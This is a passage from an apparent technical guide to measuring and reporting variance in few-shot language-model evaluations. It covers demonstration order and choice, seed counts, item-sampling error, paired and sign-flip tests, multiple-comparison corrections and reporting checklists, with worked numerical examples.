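The selection figure may also include some of the order effect. Unless the sets were sorted by class, applying the same permutation to all of them (such as putting the third example first) holds nothing constant, because the third example of one set has nothing in common with the third example of another. The selection figure would then cover both effects, and the choice of examples alone would account for only about √(2.3² − 2.0²), or 1.1 points. In that case, order would matter more than selection in these models, rather than slightly less.

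Alturayeif and colleagues drew demonstrations with five seeds. They ran each set five times because the models' generated answers could differ between runs. Performance varied by 0.03 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some sets clearly beat the zero-shot prompt, and others did worse.

Repeating each demonstration set lets the evaluator separate the effect of the demonstrations from the randomness in the output. Suppose the five repeats of a set typically have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the five set averages have a standard deviation of 5. Each average still contains output noise with a variance of 2²/5 = 0.8, so the demonstrations account for a standard deviation of √(5² − 0.8), or about 4.9 points. Here the model's randomness adds little to the spread, and the evaluator could use the extra runs to test new sets.

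The three-seed results of Hao and colleagues show how much a single run can mislead. These are accuracies on REST14, a set of restaurant reviews, with four demonstrations:

| Model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 77.73 | 73.44 | 78.12 | 76.43 ± 2.60 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 81.84 | 78.91 | 78.91 | 79.89 ± 1.69 |

The paper's main comparison reports 81.84% for Llama3.1-8B, the best result from three seeds, against 80.66% for the strongest competing method. The other two seeds scored below that method. On other datasets, the main comparison sometimes used the worst of the three seeds, so this doesn't look like deliberate selection. Hao and colleagues note that three seeds give only a coarse estimate of the variance, and that they ran the competing methods without a matching set of seeds.

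More demonstrations can reduce or increase the order effect, depending on the task. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested demonstrations with written-out reasoning, using five random orders of the same set. The standard deviation across orders grew with prompt length on reasoning tasks, whereas it had shrunk in earlier studies of ordinary classification tasks. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a long prompt makes the order unimportant.

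### When a stable average hides unstable results

Averaging over many prompts can make a model look steadier than it is. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, drew 20 demonstrations, shuffled them 20 times and measured accuracy as they added the demonstrations one by one. They repeated this with five draws, for eight models of up to 13 billion parameters on eight datasets. Average accuracy rose over the first eight demonstrations and then levelled off, but accuracy in individual orderings kept fluctuating up to 20. Whether one demonstration gave higher accuracy than none also depended on which demonstration was used.

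The error bands show the standard deviation of five averages, each taken over 20 orderings. If single orderings varied by 8 points, an average of 20 would vary by only 8/√20, or about 1.8 points, from ordering alone. The narrow band therefore shows how much the average varies, not how much results vary from one prompt to another.

Schoch and Ji also tried to find demonstrations that work well in any order. They selected the examples with the highest average accuracy and tested them again with Llama2-13B on QNLI. The scores varied less than with random examples, but they were lower whenever the prompt had more than one demonstration.

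Individual answers can also change while the score stays the same. If a model gets 80% right on 1,000 items under two seeds but misses entirely different items each time, the results differ on 400 items and the standard deviation of the score is zero. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of instability in ten current models that choose from a list of options. The study reordered the options, not any demonstrations, and its worst-case accuracy counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every order tried. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy under this worst-case count.

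Under worst-case scoring, OpenAI's Decisions API lost 2.2% of its average accuracy with four options and 55.8% with the 151 options in CLINC150, a dataset of user requests. This score counts a question as wrong if the model misses it in any order, so it cannot rise as the evaluator tries more orders, and the losses are not comparable to a standard deviation of two points. The worst-case score is the better measure if a program acts on each answer, and the standard deviation is better if only the total score matters.

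### Working out which factor is responsible

To find out which factor matters most, an evaluator could fix everything else, vary one factor and record the standard deviation. The trouble is that the result depends on where the other factors were fixed. Order may matter a lot for one set of demonstrations and hardly at all for the next. Pecher and colleagues deal with this by repeating the experiment under many settings of the other factors:

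1. Pick the factor to study, for instance order.
2. Fix all the other factors at random, run the test with N different orders, and record the mean and standard deviation of the N scores.
3. Repeat step 2 with M different settings of the other factors.
4. Average the M standard deviations. This is the *contributed deviation*, the typical effect of changing only the order.
5. Take the standard deviation of the M means. This is the *mitigated deviation*, the effect of everything else.
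6. Run the test N × M more times with all factors drawn afresh, and take the standard deviation of those scores as the total.

The *importance* of the factor is then

importance = (contributed − mitigated) / total

A score above zero means that the factor moves the results more than all the others together.

Here is a tiny invented grid with three sets of demonstrations and three orders. Each cell is an accuracy in percent.

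| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 70 | 72 | 74 | 72 | 2 |
| Set B | 79 | 80 | 81 | 80 | 1 |
| Set C | 85 | 88 | 91 | 88 | 3 |

The contributed deviation of order is (2 + 1 + 3)/3 = 2. The mitigated deviation is 8, the standard deviation of the means 72, 80 and 88. If nine fresh runs also have a standard deviation of 8, the importance of order is (2 − 8)/8 = −0.75.

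For the choice of demonstrations, the evaluator reads the same grid by columns. The three columns have standard deviations of 7.5, 8.0 and 8.5, so the contributed deviation is 8.0. The column means are 78, 80 and 82, with a standard deviation of 2, so the importance is (8 − 2)/8 = +0.75. In this example, choosing different demonstrations matters far more than reordering them. An evaluator who tested only one set would have estimated the order effect at 3 points with set C but 1 point with set B.

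### What the method found

Pecher and colleagues applied this to seven text classification datasets with 2 to 14 classes. For in-context learning they used Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Zephyr, in sizes up to 13 billion parameters. Besides the order and choice of demonstrations, they varied the pool of labelled examples and the split between training and test data. For each factor they combined 10 settings of that factor with 20 settings of the others, for a total of 200 runs, and scored the runs by macro-F1.

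Their results on SST-2 show why the averaging matters. With the other factors fixed at a single setting, changing the order of Flan-T5's demonstrations gave a standard deviation of 3.0 points, more than the total standard deviation of 2.2. Averaged over many settings, the order effect was 0.9. For Zephyr, averaging reduced the order effect from 0.96 to 0.46.

Once they controlled for the choice of demonstrations in this way, they found no consistent sensitivity to order. The average importance of order was −0.28 on the two-class datasets and +0.16 on those with more classes, where Zephyr was the only exception to the pattern. It reached 0.41 for LLaMA-2 on DBPedia, the dataset with the most classes. The choice of demonstrations was the most important factor overall, with an average score of 0.25, though not for Flan-T5 on datasets with many classes.

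Using more demonstrations made the choice of demonstrations less important in every model and dataset tested. For Zephyr on SST-2, the importance of that choice fell from 0.39 with 2 shots to 0.02 with 10. Adding demonstrations had no consistent effect on the importance of their order.

A factor with negative importance can still affect the results. Order had an importance of −0.47 for Flan-T5 on SST-2, yet reordering alone produced a standard deviation of 0.9 points out of 2.2. An evaluator who fixes the order in every run would leave this variation out of the reported spread.

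The factors also overlap. For Flan-T5 on SST-2, the contributed deviations were 2.1 for the data split, 2.2 for the pool, 2.1 for the choice of demonstrations and 0.9 for order. If the four were independent, their squares would add up to the square of the total deviation. They add up to 14.5, while the square of the total is 5.0. This is probably because a new split produces a new pool, and a new pool produces new demonstrations, so the first three figures mostly measure the same change. Reading them as one effect of about 2 points is safer than reading them as three separate effects.

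Differences in the prompts may explain why these findings seem to contradict the 2021 results. Pecher and colleagues used a format they had tuned for each dataset. When they switched to minimal formats, closer to the bare "Input:" and "Sentiment:" of the GPT-3 tests, order often became important even after averaging. The change affected Mistral and Zephyr less than Flan-T5. All four models are small by current standards, and the researchers ran three of them in compressed form to save memory, so an evaluator with a larger model should measure the effects again.

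Fine-tuning gave nearly the opposite pattern. For BERT, the importance of the order of training examples was 0.45 on SST-2 and −0.55 on DBPedia. The effect of a random choice on one kind of learning is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the other.

### The error that more seeds cannot reveal

The test items are themselves a sample. If the evaluator had collected 1,000 different reviews, the model would have got a slightly different share of them right. For a model with accuracy p on N independent items, the standard error from this source is

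√( p × (1 − p) / N )

At 80% accuracy on 1,000 items, the binomial standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points. It is 4 points with 100 items and 0.4 points with 10,000.

Running more seeds on the same items doesn't reveal error from the choice of items. Suppose the 1,000 reviews happen to include more sarcastic ones than usual, which lowers the model's score by 3 points under every seed. The mean is then 3 points too low, but the standard deviation across seeds is unchanged. Adding seeds would make the estimate of that mean more precise without correcting it.

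Pecher and colleagues found the same thing in their ablation tests. They repeated the Flan-T5 experiment on SST-2 with about 1,000 test items instead of roughly 10,000. The contributed deviation of the data split, the only factor that changes the test items, rose from 2.13 to 2.37 points, compared with the formula's prediction of about 2.5. The contributed deviations of the other three factors rose by less than 0.04 points each, because the runs compared for each of those factors used the same test items.

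The zero-shot results of Zhao and colleagues are an extreme case, with standard deviations of 0.0. On CB, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 44.6 ± 0.0, or 25 right answers out of 56. The standard error from sampling 56 items is 6.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 32% to 58%.

The usual way to estimate this error for any metric is the *bootstrap*. The evaluator draws N items at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score from the saved predictions. The spread of the scores over a thousand or more such draws estimates the sampling error. The method needs no further model runs, and it works for macro-F1, where the formula above does not apply.

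A bootstrap over items accounts for item sampling, which a set of seeds does not, but it misses the variation between seeds. In *VANTAGE-Bench*, Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on footage from fixed cameras and gave bootstrap intervals for every score. They state that the intervals cover only item sampling, not how a score would change under a different prompt or decoding setting.

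For a mean over S seeds with standard deviation s, on the same N items, the two errors combine roughly as

√( s² / S + p × (1 − p) / N )

Adding the seed and item variances slightly overstates the total, because the spread between seeds already contains some noise from individual items. With a standard deviation between seeds of s = 8 points, five seeds and 1,000 items at 80% accuracy, the seeds contribute a standard error of 3.6 points and the items 1.3, for a total of 3.8, so more seeds would help. With s = 1.5, the seeds contribute 0.7 and the items still 1.3, so more seeds would help little and the evaluator needs more test items.

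The results of Hao and colleagues are closer to the second case. Their REST14 accuracies are all multiples of 1/512, which suggests 512 test items. At 80% accuracy, sampling 512 items gives a standard error of 1.8 points, about as large as the 1.69 they report across seeds for Llama3.1-8B. The ± figure doesn't include this sampling error because the test items were the same for every seed.

### How many seeds are enough

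The standard error, s/√S, measures the uncertainty of the mean, where s is the standard deviation across seeds and S is the number of seeds. With a standard deviation of 8 points and five seeds, it is 8/√5 = 3.6 points.

To turn this into a 95% interval, the evaluator multiplies it by a value from the *t-distribution*, which is 2.78 for five runs. Many people use 1.96 instead, but that is too small for a handful of runs because it doesn't allow for the error in estimating s from the same few scores. The interval is 2.78 × 3.6, or about ±10 points, so a mean of 75% from five such seeds is compatible with a true mean anywhere from 65% to 85%.

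The table shows how this changes with the number of seeds if the measured standard deviation is 8. The last column is the 95% interval for the true standard deviation.

| Seeds | Multiplier | 95% interval on the mean | True standard deviation could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | ±19.9 | 4.2 to 50 |
| 5 | 2.78 | ±9.9 | 4.8 to 23 |
| 10 | 2.26 | ±5.7 | 5.5 to 14.6 |
| 20 | 2.09 | ±3.7 | 6.1 to 11.7 |
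| 64 | 2.00 | ±2.0 | 6.8 to 9.7 |

Three seeds give a poor estimate of the spread. The upper limit of 50 points is about the largest standard deviation that accuracies between 0 and 100% can have, so it rules out almost nothing. For the ±2.60 that Hao and colleagues report on Gemma2-2B, the interval for the true value runs from 1.4 to about 16 points. A method can also look stable by chance, because three seeds have a 22% chance of giving a standard deviation less than half the true one, compared with 9% for five seeds.

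These intervals assume that the scores follow a bell curve, but few-shot scores often don't. For example, most prompts may score around 85% while a few fall to 50%. Five seeds can easily miss the low-scoring prompts. It helps to report every score, which takes little space when there are only five.

The formula also assumes independent runs. Suppose the evaluator has time for 20 runs, and the score varies with a standard deviation of 6 points across sets of demonstrations and 4 points across orderings of a set. Running 20 different sets, each in one random order, gives a standard error of √((6² + 4²)/20), or 1.6 points. Running five sets in four orders each gives √(6²/5 + 4²/20), or 2.8 points. An evaluator who treated the second design as 20 independent runs would report an error of about 1.6, which is much too small. The grid of sets and orders helps show which factor matters, but drawing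 a new set for every run gives a more precise estimate of the mean.

A pilot run can help set the number of seeds in advance. For an interval of ±d points, the evaluator needs roughly (2s/d)² seeds, where s is the standard deviation across seeds. With a standard deviation of 8 points and a target of ±2, that is 64 seeds. Because the number depends on the square of s, an evaluator whose pilot gives half the true standard deviation will run only a quarter of the seeds needed. Ten pilot seeds are a more sensible minimum than three, and the evaluator can include them in the final sample.

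## Comparing two methods and reporting the result

Evaluators mostly run few-shot tests to compare two models, two corrections, or a new method and an old one. Each score depends on the demonstrations in the prompt, so the evaluator has to decide whether the gap between the scores is larger than chance would produce.

### Scores from different papers

The published accuracies that Cho and Inoue collected for uncorrected GPT2-XL on AGNews range from 31.7% to 65.6%. On MR, a set of film reviews with two classes, five papers report accuracies from 50.4% to 62.8% for the same model. If a new method brought GPT2-XL to 55% on AGNews, it could be reported as a gain of 23 points or a loss of 11, depending on which published baseline was used, so the only safe baseline is one that the evaluator reruns with the same prompts.

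Correcting only one side of a comparison is another way to get a misleading result. These are the zero-shot accuracies of Zhao and colleagues on AGNews:

| GPT-3 size | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7B | 44.7% | 63.2% |
| 175B | 43.9% | 73.9% |

Without calibration, the two models are level. When both are calibrated, the large model leads by 10.7 points. The calibrated small model leads the uncalibrated large one by 19.3 points. Zhao and colleagues fairly cite that last comparison to show how much calibration helps, but it would be a poor way to rank the models.

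### What the number after ± means

Papers report a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval after the ± sign, and they don't always state which. For five seeds with a standard deviation of 8 points, these would be ±8.0, ±3.6 and ±9.9 (for a 95% interval). Adding seeds shrinks the standard error and the confidence interval but not the standard deviation. Someone who will use a single prompt needs the standard deviation, while someone who wants to know which method is better on average needs the standard error or the confidence interval.

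Readers also need to know which sources of variation the reported error covers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error in parentheses under each score, along with the number of test questions. This standard error covers variation from sampling questions but not from sampling demonstrations.

Two methods can differ even if their ± ranges overlap when those ranges show standard deviations, though many readers take the overlap to mean that the methods are equal. If two methods average 75% and 80%, each with a standard deviation of 8, the ranges 67–83 and 72–88 overlap heavily. But with 100 seeds per method, the 5-point difference has a standard error of only 8 × √(2/100), or 1.1, so the second method is clearly better.

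The non-overlap rule is safer with 95% intervals, but it misses real differences. If both means have the same standard error and there are many runs, the intervals separate only when the means are 3.9 standard errors apart, while a direct test needs 2.8. *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark of automatically written software tests, counts two models as distinguishable if their intervals don't overlap. By that rule, the top model beat the runner-up in 10 of 25 settings, but the two may also differ in some of the other 15.

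### Testing two published results

A *t-test* divides the difference between two means by the standard error of that difference. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error is

SE = √( s_A² / S + s_B² / S )

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations and S is the number of seeds per method. The result, t, leads to a *p-value*, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good on average. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if p is below 0.05. Welch's version of the test, used below, allows the two standard deviations to differ.

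With four demonstrations on AGNews, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 61.0 ± 10.9 without calibration and 85.9 ± 1.3 with it, over five sets of demonstrations. The standard error of the difference is √(118.8/5 + 1.7/5) = 4.9, so t is 24.9/4.9, or 5.1, and p is about 0.007. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 11 to 38 points. Calibration clearly helped, but five sets are too few to estimate the gain precisely.

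With eight demonstrations on CB, the same model scored 59.6 ± 11.3 without calibration and 65.0 ± 7.9 with it. The gain is 5.4 points, or about three of the 56 test questions, with a standard error of 6.2 and a 95% interval from −9 to +20 points (t = 0.9, p ≈ 0.4). The published figures don't show that calibration helped here.

They don't show that it made no difference either. To argue that two methods are equivalent, the evaluator has to choose a margin in advance and show that all the plausible differences lie inside it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which tests whether compressed models still match the originals, sets the margin at 2 percentage points. In the usual version of this test, the 90% interval for the difference then has to fit between −2 and +2. The CB result falls far short of that requirement.

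Zhao and colleagues gave both methods the same five sets of demonstrations, so the runs were not independent and a paired test would be more appropriate. That test needs the individual scores, but the paper reports only means and standard deviations. Even so, the standard deviation of the differences must lie between s_A − s_B and s_A + s_B. For AGNews the limits are 9.6 and 12.2, and t is at least 4.6 anywhere between them, so the conclusion holds. For CB the limits are 3.4 and 19.2. The gain would be significant only if the two methods' scores had a correlation above about 0.96, which could be checked with the ten individual scores.

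### Comparing on the same seeds

This invented example shows how much matching can help. Methods A and B each ran on the same five sets of demonstrations:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 74 | 81 | 55 | 78 | 70.0 | 11.1 |
| B | 65 | 78 | 83 | 59 | 82 | 73.4 | 10.8 |
| B − A | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.4 | 0.9 |

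B scored higher on every seed by a similar amount, but an unpaired test gives a standard error of 6.9 points and a t of 0.5, which makes the gain look like noise. A *paired t-test* uses only the differences in the last row. Its standard error is 0.9/√5 = 0.4, t is 3.4/0.4 = 8.5, and p is about 0.001. The 95% interval for the gain is 2.3 to 4.5 points. Set 4 was a bad prompt for both methods, and taking differences removes that shared effect.

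Pairing helps less when the new method improves results on bad prompts but barely changes them on good ones, because the gain then varies from seed to seed. On AGNews, calibration cut the standard deviation from 10.9 to 1.3 points. The standard deviation of the paired differences must therefore be at least 9.6 points, so pairing could narrow the interval only slightly.

Pairing the two methods by seed takes no extra compute, but it only works if both use the same demonstrations. Two programs can draw different examples from the same seed, so it's safer to save the list of demonstrations and load it for both methods.

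The evaluator can also estimate in advance how many seeds a comparison needs. Miller gives a formula for the number of test questions, and the same arithmetic works for seeds. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ points at the 0.05 level, the evaluator needs roughly

S = 7.85 × s_d² / δ²

where s_d is the standard deviation of the paired differences. If s_d is 5 and δ is 3, that is 22 seeds, or about 24 after allowing for the small sample. Without pairing, two methods with standard deviations of 11 would need more than 200 seeds each.

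### When there are only five seeds

The t-test assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, and five differences are too few to check that. A *sign-flip test* doesn't need this assumption. If the two methods were equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. With five seeds there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the signs, and p is the share of them that give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one.

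*Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration* (2026) uses both tests to compare two ways of storing a language model's internal state across five trained models. One method had the lower average error, but it had lower error on only three of the five models. The paired t-test gave p = 0.475 and the sign-flip test gave p = 0.75, so the lower average was not evidence that the method was better.

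The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* works the same way, except that it replaces the sizes of the differences with their ranks. In the invented example, B won on all five seeds, and only two of the 32 sign patterns are that extreme, all plus and all minus. The smallest two-sided p that either test can give is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625, so neither can reach 0.05 with five seeds, however large the gain. With six seeds, the minimum drops to 0.031.

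Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense repeated each experiment with five seeds and starred differences where the Wilcoxon test gave p < 0.05. An exact two-sided test on five pairs of seed scores cannot give a p-value that low. The stars may come from a one-sided test, from more pairs (individual test items, for example), or from a common approximation that gives p = 0.043 when one method wins on all five seeds, which is too low for so few pairs. A paper that reports such a test should state what it paired and how many pairs there were.

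*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) uses eight seeds and makes six main comparisons. Dividing 0.05 by six gives a threshold of 0.0083 for each comparison. The smallest possible p-value with eight seeds is 0.0078, so a method that wins on every seed just passes. With seven seeds it would fail. The paper also notes that comparisons with very different gains can have identical p-values, which is a good reason to report the gain and its interval next to p.

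### Counting the test items as well

A paired test over seeds treats the test items as fixed. To test whether B would also do better on other reviews, the evaluator compares the two methods item by item.

Suppose that with one prompt, on 1,000 items, B corrects 60 of A's mistakes and gets 26 items wrong that A had right, for a net gain of 34 items, or 3.4 percentage points. *McNemar's test* uses only those 86 items. Its p-value, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 26 if each item were equally likely to favor either method, is below 0.001. The standard error of the gain is 0.9 points, compared with 2.0 if the evaluator treats the two scores as independent.

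Miller shows the effect with two fictional models. "Dreadnought" beats "Galleon" on two of three tests, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and loses the third by 2.5. Only the third difference is significant in the paired analysis, partly because that test has 5,000 questions and one of the others has 164.

A model's results on related items may not be independent. When several questions share one passage, a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. On the reading test DROP, Miller measured a standard error of 1.34 points when accounting for this dependence and 0.44 when ignoring it. A classification test has the same problem if it includes many tweets by one author or many sentences from one review.

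A *two-level bootstrap* covers the seeds and the items together:

1. Draw as many seeds as there are, at random and with repeats.
2. Draw as many test items as there are, also with repeats. Use the same items for every seed and for both methods.
3. Compute the average gain of B over A on this sample.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the gains is the interval.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* plans to report such an interval, the standard deviation across seeds, and an item interval for each seed, so readers can see which source of error is larger.

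The method breaks down with very few seeds. With three, one resample in 27 (3.7%) consists of the worst seed drawn three times. The interval cuts off only 2.5% of resamples at each end, so the seed part of the interval runs from the worst seed to the best. *Commutator Memory* (2026) used three seeds with ten trials each in six comparisons. All six intervals excluded zero when the analysis treated the 30 trials as independent, but only three did when it resampled whole seeds. The paper considers even those intervals too coarse for formal conclusions.

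*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) has a simpler design. Each of its five seeds also draws a new sample of test items, so an ordinary t-interval over the seeds accounts for variation from both the seeds and the test items. This works if the item pool is much larger than each sample. Otherwise the samples share many items and the interval is too narrow.

### Several methods or several datasets

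Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the 0.05 level produced at least one false winner in 19% of simulations. The *Bonferroni correction*, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. *Holm's correction* is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

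Mandujano Reyes then compared six open models with about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 exam questions. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after it. One of those three was no longer significant under another equally defensible analysis, where its p-value was 0.0034 and the threshold was 0.0033. Rankings of methods this close together depend on the choice of test.

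When a score is averaged over datasets, the standard deviation across them shows only that some datasets are harder than others. In Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's results for Llama 3.1 8B, uncorrected macro-F1 ranged from 28.2 to 83.8 over eight datasets, with a standard deviation of about 21 points. *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (Tonoy, Ghiasvand and colleagues, 2026) omits the ± from its average rows for this reason.

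Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report averages of 54.2 ± 3.7 for the uncorrected model and 63.5 ± 2.8 for their method. The ± matches the average of the eight datasets' standard deviations across seeds. The correct figure is the standard deviation of the average, which is smaller because good and bad draws partly cancel. It would be about 1.6 and 1.3 points if the datasets vary independently, and reporting it would have made the evidence look stronger.

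The average gain of 9.3 points is reliable for these eight datasets because it is many times larger than the seed noise. The gain on a ninth dataset is harder to predict because the gains range from −5.8 to +26.7 points across datasets. A paired t-test with one gain per dataset gives a confidence interval from −0.6 to +19.1 points. This is weak evidence that the method would help on a new task, unless that task resembles the ones with many long labels, where the method gained most.

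### Choosing after seeing the scores

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of five seeds lies, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the true mean. With a standard deviation of 8 points, a paper that reports the best seed overstates the method's score by about 9 points on average. Picking the best of ten equally good prompts on the test set likewise overstates the score, by an average of 1.54 standard deviations. Pecher and colleagues warn that this can create an impression of progress where there is none, even without any intent to deceive.

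Prompt formats leave even more room for lucky choices. Voronov and colleagues retested two methods for choosing demonstrations, ITM and z-ICL, whose original papers had each used a single format, different from the other's. Over three sets of demonstrations with ten random formats each, ITM beat random examples on average in most cases, but its results varied a lot with the format. Z-ICL was more consistent but did worse. They acknowledge that differences between their setup and the original ones may explain part of this. When they varied the format in the original implementations, the results again depended heavily on it.

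Choosing the prompt on a separate labelled set avoids the inflated score, but it changes what the experiment shows. If an evaluator picks the best of 50 four-shot prompts using 1,000 labelled examples, the result depends on 1,004 labels, and someone who has only four can't reproduce it. Some researchers reserve the term *true few-shot* for tests in which every choice uses only the few labels available. Either setting is legitimate as long as the paper reports the total number of labels and every method gets the same number. Comparing a tuned new method with an untuned baseline is another case of correcting only one side.

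Writing down the main comparison in advance removes much of the temptation to pick a favorable one after seeing the results. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026) names one competing method as the reference before running the test. It also compares its own method with whichever of 17 competitors did best in each column. This second comparison is harder to win because the best of 17 scores probably includes some luck, so a win there is stronger evidence for the new method.

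### One standard prompt or many sampled ones

Fixing the prompts for everyone, as Cho and Inoue's toolkit does, makes results from different papers comparable and avoids running extra seeds. But Cho and Inoue ask why one simple template should be representative, and they conclude that finding the most general one is an ill-defined task. They defend the fixed prompts by noting that larger models did better on the benchmark, as researchers would expect. Across 29 models, size accounted for about 69% of the variation in the probability given to the right label. This shows that the fixed prompts can distinguish small models from large ones. It's weaker evidence that they can rank two corrections whose scores differ by one point, since the ranking could change with the template.

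NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction for test questions. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the benchmark's own questions, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider intervals, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Similarly, testing with fixed prompts measures how well a model does with those prompts. To claim that a method helps with few-shot prompts in general, the evaluator has to sample prompts, preferably varying the format as well as the demonstrations.

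An evaluator can combine the two approaches by reporting the score on the standard prompts for comparison with other papers, then running both methods on ten or more sampled prompts to support the general claim.

### When the mean is the wrong summary

Suppose method C scores 84, 85, 86, 85 and 50 over five seeds, and method D scores 78, 78, 79, 77 and 78. Both average 78%. C is better if the evaluator has enough labelled data to notice and discard a bad prompt, but D is safer if someone will write one prompt and use it unchecked.

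One seed can also dominate an average. In one experiment in *Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration*, a single seed out of five accounted for 95.7% of one method's total error, so that method's average mostly reflects one bad run.

Zhao and colleagues report that calibration improved both mean and worst-case accuracy. Comparing worst-case accuracy requires the same number of runs for each method. The lowest of five scores is a poor estimate of the worst case, since a sixth prompt has a one-in-six chance of scoring lower still. An evaluator needs 29 seeds to have a 95% chance of sampling at least one of the worst tenth of prompts.

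### What to report

In early 2026, NIST asked for comments on a draft about running automated benchmarks, and the agency's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) already covers the basics. Authors should state what varied between runs, how they computed the error bars, what they assumed, and whether the bars are standard deviations or standard errors. The checklist also warns against symmetric error bars that extend beyond the possible range. Zhao and colleagues' 95.5 ± 4.6 on one ATIS task, for example, reaches 100.1%.

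The table adds the points that matter for few-shot evaluations and fills them in for methods A and B, where B is batch calibration. All the results are invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and how it answered | Open model with 8 billion parameters, exact version named, label probabilities |
| Test data | 1,000 film reviews, 500 per class |
| All labels used | 8 demonstrations per prompt, plus 200 reviews for choosing the correction |
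| Prompt | One format, printed in full, chosen before testing |
| Demonstrations | 4 per class, drawn and shuffled at random, one set for the whole test |
| Seeds | 1 to 5, with the same demonstrations for both methods |
| Metric | Accuracy |
| Every score, uncorrected | 62, 74, 81, 55, 78 |
| Every score, corrected | 65, 78, 83, 59, 82 |
| Mean ± standard deviation (divisor 4) | 70.0 ± 11.1 uncorrected, 73.4 ± 10.8 corrected |
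| Gain, with 95% interval over seeds | +3.4 (2.3 to 4.5), paired t-test |
| Gain, with 95% interval over seeds and items | +3.4 (1.8 to 5.0), two-level bootstrap |
| Share of "Positive" answers | 71% uncorrected, 52% corrected |
| What else the evaluator tried | Two other corrections, on the 200 reviews only |
| What stayed fixed | Format, label words, model |

A summary sentence can then be short and still include the size of the gain and the conditions: "Batch calibration raised accuracy by 3.4 points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.0) over five balanced sets of eight demonstrations, with one prompt format." Five seeds and one format are far too little evidence for the general claim that "batch calibration improves few-shot accuracy."
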